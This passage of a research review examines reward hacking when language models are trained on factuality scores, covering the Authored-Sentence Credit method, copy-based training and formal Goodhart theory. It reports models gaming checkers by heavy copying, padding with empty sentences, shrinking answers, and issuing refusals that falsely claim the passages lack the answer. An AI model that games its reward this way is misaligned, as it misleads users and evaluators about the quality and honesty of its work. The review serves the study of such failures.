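This only works if the checker accepts refusals, and it must have accepted most of them for the reward to stay at 92. A refusal can also count as an empty sentence, presumably because the claim that the answer is missing is true when checked against the question alone. The two columns therefore partly measure the same behaviour.

A refusal can also be false, since it claims that the passages do not contain the answer. One question was about what Linux is, what it does and why it is popular. The passages described Linux as a secure, fast and reliable operating system, but the model trained with the copy penalty replied that they did not contain the answer. Gemma judged that the passages answered the question at least in part for 47.2% of the 3,821 refusals from the four models trained this way.

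About 3,000 of those refusals came from Qwen3.5-9B, so at least three in ten of that model's refusals must have been of this kind. Yet when Gemma checked the same model's authored sentences one by one, it marked no more than 1.5% as unsupported on any dataset. "The passages don't contain the answer" is debatable when they contain part of it, but some of these refusals must have been plainly false. Refusing therefore made the model less useful and also produced unfaithful sentences that a held-out judge accepted.

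Preference training avoided the refusals. DPO raised the copy share to 53.4%, as expected when the better-supported answer in each pair often copies more. Pham and colleagues then built pairs whose copy shares differed by no more than 0.02, and copying still rose, to 44.9%. This is possibly because the checker also accepts authored sentences more often when they stay close to the source. It accepted 74.8% of the authored sentences least similar to any passage sentence and 91.4% of the most similar ones, so matching the pairs on five-word runs still leaves an incentive to stay close to the source's wording. The side effects were the mildest of any method in the table, but the reward rose by only 3.3 points.

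*MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical question answerer that does its own searching. It argues that such a model could also game the metric by retrieving too little, to avoid having to ground its answer, or so much that almost any claim is supported. Its reward gives credit for a correct answer only when the answer passes a faithfulness threshold, and penalises an empty set of evidence and each search. The argument is a plausible reason for the design, not a measurement of what models do.

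### One reward for several sentences

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. For example, suppose a group has two answers to the question "Why is the council closing the Mill Lane footbridge?", and the only passage is the notice from the local paper. All three sentences in the first answer are supported, so its reward is 1. Only one of the two sentences in the second answer is supported, so its reward is 0.5. After scaling, every sentence in the first answer gets an advantage of +1 and every sentence in the second gets −1. The last two columns of the table show the method that Pham and colleagues propose instead, with invented checker probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for the two grounded sentences.

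| Answer | Sentence | Kind | GRPO advantage | Credit | Sentence advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Engineers inspected the Mill Lane footbridge in January and found rust in two of its six supports. | Copied | +1 | 0 | −0.81 |
| First | The council is closing the footbridge. | Empty | +1 | 0 | −0.81 |
| First | The work is expected to last eight months. | Grounded | +1 | 0.85 | +1.44 |
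| Second | An inspection turned up rust in a third of the supports. | Grounded | −1 | 0.68 | +0.99 |
| Second | A shuttle bus will run in the meantime. | Unsupported | −1 | 0 | −0.81 |

GRPO makes the copied sentence and the empty one more likely, but it makes the careful paraphrase in the second answer less likely because that answer also mentions the shuttle bus.

Pham and colleagues counted how often this happens in samples from the untrained models. Among sentences whose answer didn't score exactly the group's average, GRPO would reinforce 75.5% of the grounded sentences, 72.0% of the copied ones, 58.8% of the empty ones and 20.7% of the unsupported ones. So the whole-answer reward discourages unsupported sentences fairly well but barely separates copied sentences from grounded ones.

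Scoring sentences separately would protect the careful paraphrase, but it would not discourage copying, because the passages fully support a copied sentence. For comparison, the researchers trained models on a reward that scores each sentence only for support. These models copied more than the untrained ones in every test.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both what earns a reward and what it is compared with. A sentence $y$ has to pass three tests to earn credit:

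- Fewer than half of its words are copied from the passages.
- The checker does not find it supported by the question alone.
- The checker gives it a probability $p$ above 0.5 of being supported by the passages.

A sentence that fails any of them gets a credit of 0. One that passes them all gets

$$r=1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}=1+\log_2 p,$$

which is 0 at the threshold and 1 when the checker is certain. Unlike a pass-or-fail credit, it keeps rising above the threshold, from 0.14 at a probability of 0.55 to 0.93 at 0.95.

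The credits of all the sentences in all the sampled answers then form one group. Each sentence gets the advantage $(r-\mu)/(\sigma+\epsilon)$, where $r$ is its credit, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in a sentence gets that sentence's advantage. The KL penalty stays in place, and the method needs one more call to the checker for each authored sentence but no extra model.

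Pham and colleagues prove that a copied, empty or rejected sentence always receives the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earned credit. Such a sentence has a credit of 0, the minimum, and the advantage formula preserves the order of the credits. The advantages in a group also add up to zero. For a given group mean and standard deviation, a sentence's advantage doesn't depend on its length or the length of its answer.

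The guarantee covers only sentences that the checker rejects, so an unsupported sentence that the checker accepts still earns credit. A close paraphrase that avoids five-word runs counts as authored. The result also does not limit the number of sentences in an answer. Because the method scores each sentence separately, it cannot penalise repetition or a pair of true sentences that mislead when read together.

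None of the three tests checks whether a sentence is relevant, either. In the footbridge example, the copied sentence about rust is the best reply to the question, but it gets the same negative advantage as the invented sentence about the shuttle bus. The sentence about the length of the work gets the highest advantage, though it doesn't answer the question. A model trained with ASC drifted similarly in one of the paper's sample answers. When asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, it gave the tax rules correctly, then added that jackpot winners can take a single cash payout or 30 annual payments. Chen and colleagues had to add a relevance term to their reward because of this kind of drift.

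### Lower error rates and more authored text

Pham and colleagues trained four models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on those two datasets and on three it hadn't seen in training, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. Gemma-4-31B judged which authored sentences were unsupported. A smaller version of MiniCheck, also kept out of training, counted the supported authored sentences per answer. The table shows averages over the five datasets for two of the models.

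| Model and training | Authored sentences unsupported (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Words per answer | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, none | 4.7 | 2.17 | 28.1 | 97 | 27.9 | 4.9 |
| KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.03 | 27.2 | 83 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| Copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.22 | 6.2 | 29 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Support score per sentence | 3.1 | 2.16 | 30.9 | 92 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
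| ASC | 2.9 | 3.04 | 22.2 | 109 | 13.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 17.9 | 1.06 | 38.0 | 50 | 24.2 | 4.7 |
| KL penalty | 12.5 | 1.10 | 41.3 | 49 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Copy penalty | 12.2 | 1.41 | 15.5 | 40 | 29.6 | 7.0 |
| Support score per sentence | 10.7 | 1.04 | 42.6 | 50 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| ASC | 10.9 | 1.57 | 24.8 | 55 | 13.7 | 0.7 |

Across the 20 combinations, ASC cut the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. The error rate fell in all 20, and in 14 of them the drop was too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer fell in 16 and never rose significantly, so the model wasn't lowering its error rate just by adding more supported sentences.

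ASC's main advantage over the other methods is that it avoids shortcuts. The other methods cut the error rate by 31% to 36% at the median, and scoring each sentence only for support gave a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models. But the other methods nearly always led to more copying, shorter answers, more refusals or more empty sentences. Pham and colleagues count a result as a shortcut if the percentage of copying, refusals or empty sentences rises by more than three points, or if answers fall below 85% of their original length. By that rule, 55 of the 60 results from the three comparison methods were shortcuts, and none of ASC's were. With a margin of ten points, the 55 falls to 29, while ASC has no shortcuts at any margin they tried.

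The 46% increase also overstates how much more a reader learns. It counts only authored sentences, so turning a copied sentence into a paraphrase adds one to the count without adding a fact. Three of the datasets come with reference answers, which Gemma broke into key points. The untrained models' answers conveyed 45.0% of those points and ASC's conveyed 46.8%. Exact match on ASQA changed by at most about one point.

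Human annotators provided a check that doesn't depend on any model. For each of 250 questions from ELI5, one of the unseen datasets, two annotators judged one random authored sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the version trained with ASC, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

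That is a cut of about a quarter, while Gemma's figures for the same model and dataset fell by well over a third, from 27.9% to 17.4%. As with Roit and colleagues' summariser, the automatic judge found fewer errors than people did, and its figures showed a larger relative improvement. The gap between the judge and people is much smaller here, and some of it may be noise, with 250 sentences from each model.

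ASC doesn't seem to have taught the models to copy just below the threshold. Of their authored sentences, 9.2% had a copy share between 0.4 and 0.5, compared with 11.3% for the untrained models. Slightly reworded copies of passage sentences also became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Two language-model judges compared complete answers for overall quality and were told to treat quotation as neither a merit nor a fault. Against the untrained models, ASC's answers won 51.0% of comparisons with one judge and 49.1% with the other, counting ties as half a win. Answers under the KL penalty won about 43%, and those under the copy penalty won 31% to 35%. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in eight. The safest reading is that ASC reduced errors without making the answers worse.

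### What each part contributes

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. The first column is a plain average of the error rates they report for the five datasets.

| Version | Authored sentences unsupported (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Empty sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 13.3 |
| Without the copy test | 2.5 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 11.2 |
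| Without the test for empty sentences | 4.0 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
| One advantage for the whole answer | 4.0 | 3.3 | 25.1 | 18.3 |
| Pass-or-fail credit | 3.5 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 12.8 |

The test for empty sentences reduced errors as well as padding. Without it, the error rate on ExpertQA, another of the unseen datasets, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Going back to one advantage per answer gave the most supported sentences but also more errors, which fits the account that GRPO reinforces whatever appears in the same answer as good sentences.

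Removing the copy test lowered the error rate slightly. The policy copied more than the untrained model did and wrote fewer sentences of its own, but those sentences were at least as reliable. The copy test is useful only if a developer wants the model to use its own words. Pham and colleagues say that an ordinary support reward already provides quotation for applications that prefer it, but their results make that doubtful, because the unpenalised version produced 14-word answers. ASC without the copy test would be a better starting point.

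### Fewer refusals, including the correct ones

A refusal usually gets no reward under ASC because it counts as unsupported or empty, so the models trained on it nearly stopped refusing. This was not clearly an improvement, because Gemma classified 85.4% of the untrained models' 575 refusals as cases where the passages lacked the answer.

ASC answered most of the questions that the untrained models had correctly refused. Only 5.5% of the authored sentences in those answers were unsupported, so the answers were mostly faithful to passages that didn't address the question. Gemma chose ASC's answer over the refusal in only 32.3% of the 181 comparisons. The rule for shortcuts doesn't count this loss, because it treats a rise in refusals as a failure but not a fall. Pham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for refusing when the passages lack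 the answer.

Several other things limit how far the results generalise. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier systems. Each comparison method was trained only once per model, and so was ASC on the two Llama models. All the methods used the same reward checker. There seems to be no independent replication yet.

### Training a model to copy

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* takes nearly the opposite view. It proposes copying as the remedy for models that rely more on what they learned in training than on the passage they are given. It also notes that a quotation serves as its own evidence, which matters in medicine, where a reader may not be able to judge a paraphrase.

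The method produces six answers to each question. Three are ordinary, and three copy heavily, either by ordering extracted sentences, by joining them with short transitions, or by revising a draft until its copying score is high enough. Automatic checks remove answers that are unfaithful, off-topic or hard to read, and a language-model judge ranks the rest. When the correct answer is known, the method attaches it to the best copying answer and attaches wrong answers to the other copying answers. DPO then trains the model to prefer the best answer.

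Trained on only 365 questions, the models scored 89% to 93% on FaithEval, a test whose passages contradict well-known facts. That was 12 to 25 points above the best competing method. This measure is multiple choice, so it tests whether a model answers from the passage, not whether it writes faithful sentences, which is what Pham and colleagues measured.

Part of the lead also comes from the training data. FaithEval supplied 241 of the 365 training questions, though none of these were used in the test. The strongest competitor had trained on ConFiQA, another set of passages with altered facts, and on the ConFiQA test it beat the copying model in all three parts with Llama 3 and narrowly in two of three with Mistral. Without the attached answers, the copying model's accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Leaving out the heavily copied answers also lowered accuracy, so copying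 seems to have contributed something.

The model copied selectively. Its reasoning had a coverage of 0.84 and a density of 10.5, compared with 0.55 and 2.7 for ordinary prompting. A rival method that adjusts decoding to favour copied words copied nearly everything, with a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50, but its reasoning contained the correct answer on FaithEval only 17.9% of the time, about half as often as ordinary prompting.

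Both papers find that copied text is usually safe, so they disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest. They do disagree about whether copied text is what the reader needs. Pham and colleagues offer fairly little direct evidence that moderate copying does harm. Their models trained on sentence-level support copied more than the untrained models, but the two judges rated their answers almost as highly. The clearest losses came when answers relied on copying and were also very short.

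Copying needs a passage that states the answer. On medical questions where experts had readily agreed about the evidence, training Llama 3 to copy raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9%. On questions where the experts had first disagreed, its accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama 3.1's fell slightly. According to the paper, this is expected because ambiguous evidence may contain no sentence that settles the question, and incomplete passages are the method's main limitation.

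## What the theory of reward hacking explains about these cases

A factuality score is a proxy, a number that stands in for a goal that is impractical to measure directly. Theorists have studied when optimising a proxy harms the goal. Their results explain some of the failures above well and others poorly.

### When a proxy ranks two policies the wrong way round

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains a pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

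$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Factual precision is hackable as a proxy for the quality of a summary. For the earlier model that could make five claims of varying risk, precision ranks a policy that keeps only the safest claim (0.99) above one that keeps the safest three (0.947). But keeping three gives the reader on average 1.85 more supported claims and only 0.15 more unsupported ones. The ranking is therefore wrong unless one unsupported claim harms the reader more than about twelve supported claims help.

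A simplified proxy can sometimes ignore details without ever reversing a ranking. Skalse and colleagues discuss a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If its reward covers two of the rooms, no choice of rooms that scores higher is actually worse. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. Roughly, a proxy can leave details out if all of them together matter less than any one detail it includes. Factual precision doesn't meet this condition, because the coverage and relevance it leaves out matter far too much.

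Even simplifications that look harmless can be hacked once a policy can act at random, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same value) or they are equivalent (they rank all policies identically). The invented example below shows why, using a checker that makes no mistakes.

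| Policy | True quality | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes a detailed, faithful summary | 3 | 1 |
| Always writes a vague, faithful summary | 1 | 1 |
| Always invents the summary | −5 | 0 |
| Detailed 90% of the time, invented 10% | 2.2 | 0.9 |

Among the first three policies, the support score ties the detailed summary with the vague one but doesn't reverse any ranking. The mixed policy in the last row is better than the vague policy but scores lower, so the tie is enough to make the score hackable.

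The theorem also holds for the set of policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum, so considering only policies that score well doesn't help. If a developer is only choosing from a finite set, such as a dozen finished summarisers, some non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result. The result fails when there are only two policies and their true rewards differ, because any proxy that separates them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it. Even when an unhackable proxy exists, factual precision may not be one.

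The definition is very strict because it counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely training is to reach it. A real network also can't represent every possible policy, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the summarisers in these experiments. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

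### Which habits training amplifies

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out which way a policy will drift. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their first results hold for any trait of a text. Let $g$ measure the trait, $r$ the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of optimisation, which rises as the KL penalty gets lighter. For the policy that best balances reward against the penalty, the average amount of the trait changes by

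$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{start}}\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}.$$

A trait therefore becomes more common if it tends to occur with high reward among the texts the starting model already writes. Best-of-n selection works the same way, but weights each text by a power of its reward's quantile instead of $e^{\beta r}$.

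For a trait that a text either has or lacks, the change is also proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of the starting model's texts that have it. This would explain why a policy is unlikely to discover a stock phrase that its starting model almost never writes, but can easily come to refuse more questions if its starting model already refuses 6% of them.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the best policy under a very light penalty is close to the starting model with all its failing texts removed. Suppose the model copies a fifth of its sentences, and the checker passes 98.1% of copied sentences and 87.8% of those the model words itself, in line with the human labels in RAGTruth. Removing the failures raises the share of copied sentences only from 20% to 21.8%.

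Length changes much more. Suppose half of a model's answers have one sentence and half have eight, and each sentence passes independently with a probability of 0.9. Then 90% of the one-sentence answers pass in full, compared with 43% of the eight-sentence answers. Keeping only the answers that pass in full raises the share with one sentence from 50% to 68%. This fits Pham and colleagues' result on ASQA with a KL penalty, where copying barely changed but answers became a fifth shorter.

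Without a penalty, small advantages can compound. If each round of training removed the failing sentences and started from the previous round's model, copying would rise from 20% to about 70% after 20 rounds. GRPO doesn't work in separate rounds like these, but it does keep updating the latest policy.

The strength of optimisation can change the direction of drift. Suppose the checker accepts 60% of refusals, while the eight-sentence answers still have an average support share of 0.9. Weak optimisation makes refusals rarer because their average reward is lower, but strong optimisation makes them more common because only full scores count, and 60% of refusals get one compared with 43% of the eight-sentence answers. A short trial run could therefore mislead a developer about the effect of a longer one.

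Shapira and colleagues trace the reward for sycophancy to annotators who favour agreement. The reward for copying or brevity can arise without annotator bias, because copied sentences are in fact supported more often and short answers contain fewer errors, so more accurate labels would not remove it.

They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops agreement from rising above its original rate. A similar change aimed at copying would control only copying, and other habits could still grow, much as refusals did under Pham and colleagues' copy penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) is about this problem, in which correcting one bias redirects the optimisation elsewhere.

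### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure occurs because a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest proxy value also picks a lot of noise. If both are normally distributed and independent, the expected gain in the goal is only a fraction of the gain in the proxy:

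$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{goal})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{goal})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. This fits well with Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, which selected the best of 64 summaries. The gain was larger when measured with the reward model used for selection than with independently pretrained ones.

The theory also explains why a checker can't select perfectly. Suppose 30% of a model's candidate summaries are faithful, and the checker accepts 95% of faithful ones and 10% of unfaithful ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 285 faithful summaries and 70 unfaithful ones, so about 80% of the accepted summaries are faithful. That is a large improvement on 30%, but about a fifth of the accepted summaries are unfaithful ones that the checker accepted by mistake.

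Extremal failure happens when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose that after training against this checker, 30% of the model's summaries are still faithful, but its errors have shifted towards kinds that the checker accepts 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 summaries, 285 faithful and 420 unfaithful ones now pass, so 40% of the accepted summaries are faithful. The developer sees the pass rate rise from 36% to 71%, and every selected summary still passes.

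Something similar seems to have happened to Roit and colleagues' summariser. Its summaries became much more faithful, but most of the remaining errors passed the checker.

Brevity can turn into an extremal failure too. Roit and colleagues' raters thought that summaries with fewer details captured the main idea more often. Pushing the same incentive much further produced the 14-word answers in Pham and colleagues' experiment.

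*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a partial defence against reward hacking when selecting among outputs. Plain best-of-n, which always takes the output with the highest reward, performs well if the developer tunes n but remains open to reward hacking. The alternative samples from the outputs above a fixed quantile of the reward, such as the top quarter, and its performance doesn't deteriorate as n grows. It wouldn't remove the 420 unfaithful summaries in the example, though, because they have already passed.

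In a causal failure, someone intervenes on the metric, or on something related to it, and breaks the metric's connection with the goal. A teacher who changes the grades in the register raises the metric without teaching the students anything. Ramprasad and Wallace did much the same when they added "the document discusses" to unfaithful summaries. Copying fits this description poorly, because a copied sentence is more likely to be supported by the source.

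Adversarial failure requires an agent with its own goals that reacts to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term "adversarial" for policies that actively manipulate the proxy, and assumes that the models of 2022 were too weak to do this. None of the trained summarisers clearly fits, since ordinary updates towards higher reward are enough to explain an answer like "A film was made." A company that tuned its model to rank higher on a public hallucination leaderboard would be a better example.

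### How a checker learns the wrong signals

Checkers learn from labelled examples, and tiny flaws in those examples can have large effects. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with Sudoku, where a program can verify every answer. A small model received the first part of a completed grid and had to write the rest. Its reward came from a classifier trained to recognise valid grids.

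In one experiment, the classifier's million training examples included 500 invalid grids labelled as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other example did. The classifier was still 99.3% accurate on held-out data, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7. Its reward was above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. A model trained only to imitate the positive examples got 74.7% right.

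Reward hacking can occur even when all the labels are correct, as they were in another experiment. There, 99.9% of the invalid grids happened to repeat a number among their last nine, so the classifier learned to look for repetition and reached 99.9% accuracy. The trained model mostly avoided repetition, but 92.8% of its non-repeating grids were invalid.

Pang and colleagues found the same thing in Chinese-to-English translation, using a reward learned from experts' marks on individual errors, with the KL penalty on throughout. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of errors, and during training the share of translations with an ellipsis rose above three quarters. In other runs the model overused the word "conduct", and one translation had countries "conduct the evidence".

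A reward can also fail on texts unlike those in its training data. When all the training grids ended in 1, the classifier wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids with that ending and 659 in 1,000 with other endings. The trained model's reward again passed 0.8, though fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

The closest experiment to the cases above used AgreeSum, a task in which a summary must be faithful to every article in a cluster. The reward was a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy, trained on summaries of at least seven tokens. After the summariser was trained on this reward, over 90% of its summaries had two tokens or fewer. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of short summaries in the classifier's training data, but concede that the articles may technically entail a near-empty summary.

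That concession affects how well the remedy works. They regard repeated human labelling of the latest model's outputs as an effective way to fix a reward, and it should work for grids that end in 7. But if annotators only judge whether the articles support a two-word summary, some will accept it, and a classifier trained on their labels will keep accepting such summaries. The annotators would also have to judge whether the summary is useful.

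These experiments used small models and, for Sudoku, deliberately planted flaws, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often. They also show that high accuracy on held-out examples is weak evidence that a checker is safe to train against.

### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how quickly quality deteriorates as a language model is optimised against a proxy reward. Human labels for the many models tested would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the true or "gold" reward. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, that learned from its choices. The researchers then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

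The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how soon it reverses (a different $\beta$ from the one in Shapira and colleagues' formula). Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimised further before the gain reversed. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

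As an invented example, let $\alpha$ be 1 and $\beta$ be 0.25. Best-of-n then peaks at $d=2$, or about 147 candidates, and eight candidates already give 80% of the maximum improvement. The gold score falls back to its starting value only at about 24 million candidates. With these numbers, adding candidates past the peak lowers the gold score fairly slowly, but reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point.

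The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers who measured this warn that the result may depend on their training settings. The result agrees with Pham and colleagues' argument that a heavier penalty would shrink the gains and the side effects together.

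Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. Correcting the training objective for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

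Both curves measure quality with another model rather than human judges. None of the factuality experiments above collected human judgements at enough stages of training to draw a comparable curve. Roit and colleagues came closest, collecting human judgements of attribution before training and at two strengths of regularisation. Attribution was highest with the lighter regularisation, but three points are too few to show whether or where it would have peaked.

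Tracking the effects of optimising a factuality reward would probably require two curves, one for human-judged faithfulness and one for usefulness. Faithfulness might never fall, because a policy can keep reducing the risk of error by putting less information in its summaries. Usefulness should fall much earlier, as exact match did in Pham and colleagues' run without a penalty.

### A score with a ceiling

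In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of a text and $X$ is the error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed (extreme values are rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution), a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful than it.

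A policy can raise its average reward by occasionally producing texts with huge reward errors. Suppose one text in a million from the original model has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such texts 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If one text in ten billion has an error above 100,000, writing such texts once in 10,000 times gives the same gain at a divergence of about 0.001. The more extreme the error, the less the policy has to change to get the same gain, so a KL penalty does not prevent this.

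If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

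Neither result applies directly to a factuality score. A support share can't exceed 1, so it can't have a heavy upper tail, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The logarithm of an entailment probability, which Roit and colleagues used, also has an upper limit, at 0. The optimistic theorem doesn't apply because the value of a summary of one article presumably has a limit too, and because the errors aren't independent of quality.

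The failures themselves also look different. When the answers of Pham and colleagues' models shrank to a few words, no text was receiving an absurdly high score. The problem was that good and useless answers were both close to the maximum. If quality is also on a scale from 0 to 1, the error of a text with a full score is

$$X=U-V=1-V,$$

which is exactly the amount of quality it lacks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and value explains why light-tailed reward models can still be over-optimised. At the ceiling of a factuality score, the dependence is complete.

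A KL penalty is also weak here, for a different reason. The starting model already writes many texts that score 1, so the policy can reach the maximum without moving far. If the starting model gets a full score on 40% of its answers, a policy that writes only those answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. The penalty can still keep the policy from concentrating on the emptiest of those answers.

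El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. Padding that leaves a summary's other claims unchanged is close to the weak form, and the 14-word answers show the strong form. Although these names fit, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's explanation doesn't carry over to a bounded score, because they prove that the difference between the two forms depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

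Capping a reward also has a drawback. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. Scoring a summary by its share of supported claims has a similar effect, since a summary with thirty claims, all supported, scores no higher than one with a single supported claim. Chen and colleagues' detail term, $\lambda\log(1+F)$, keeps rising with the number of supported claims, but slowly. At their larger weight of 0.1, going from 30 supported claims to 3,000 would add only 0.46 to the reward, so a heavy tail seems unlikely there as well.
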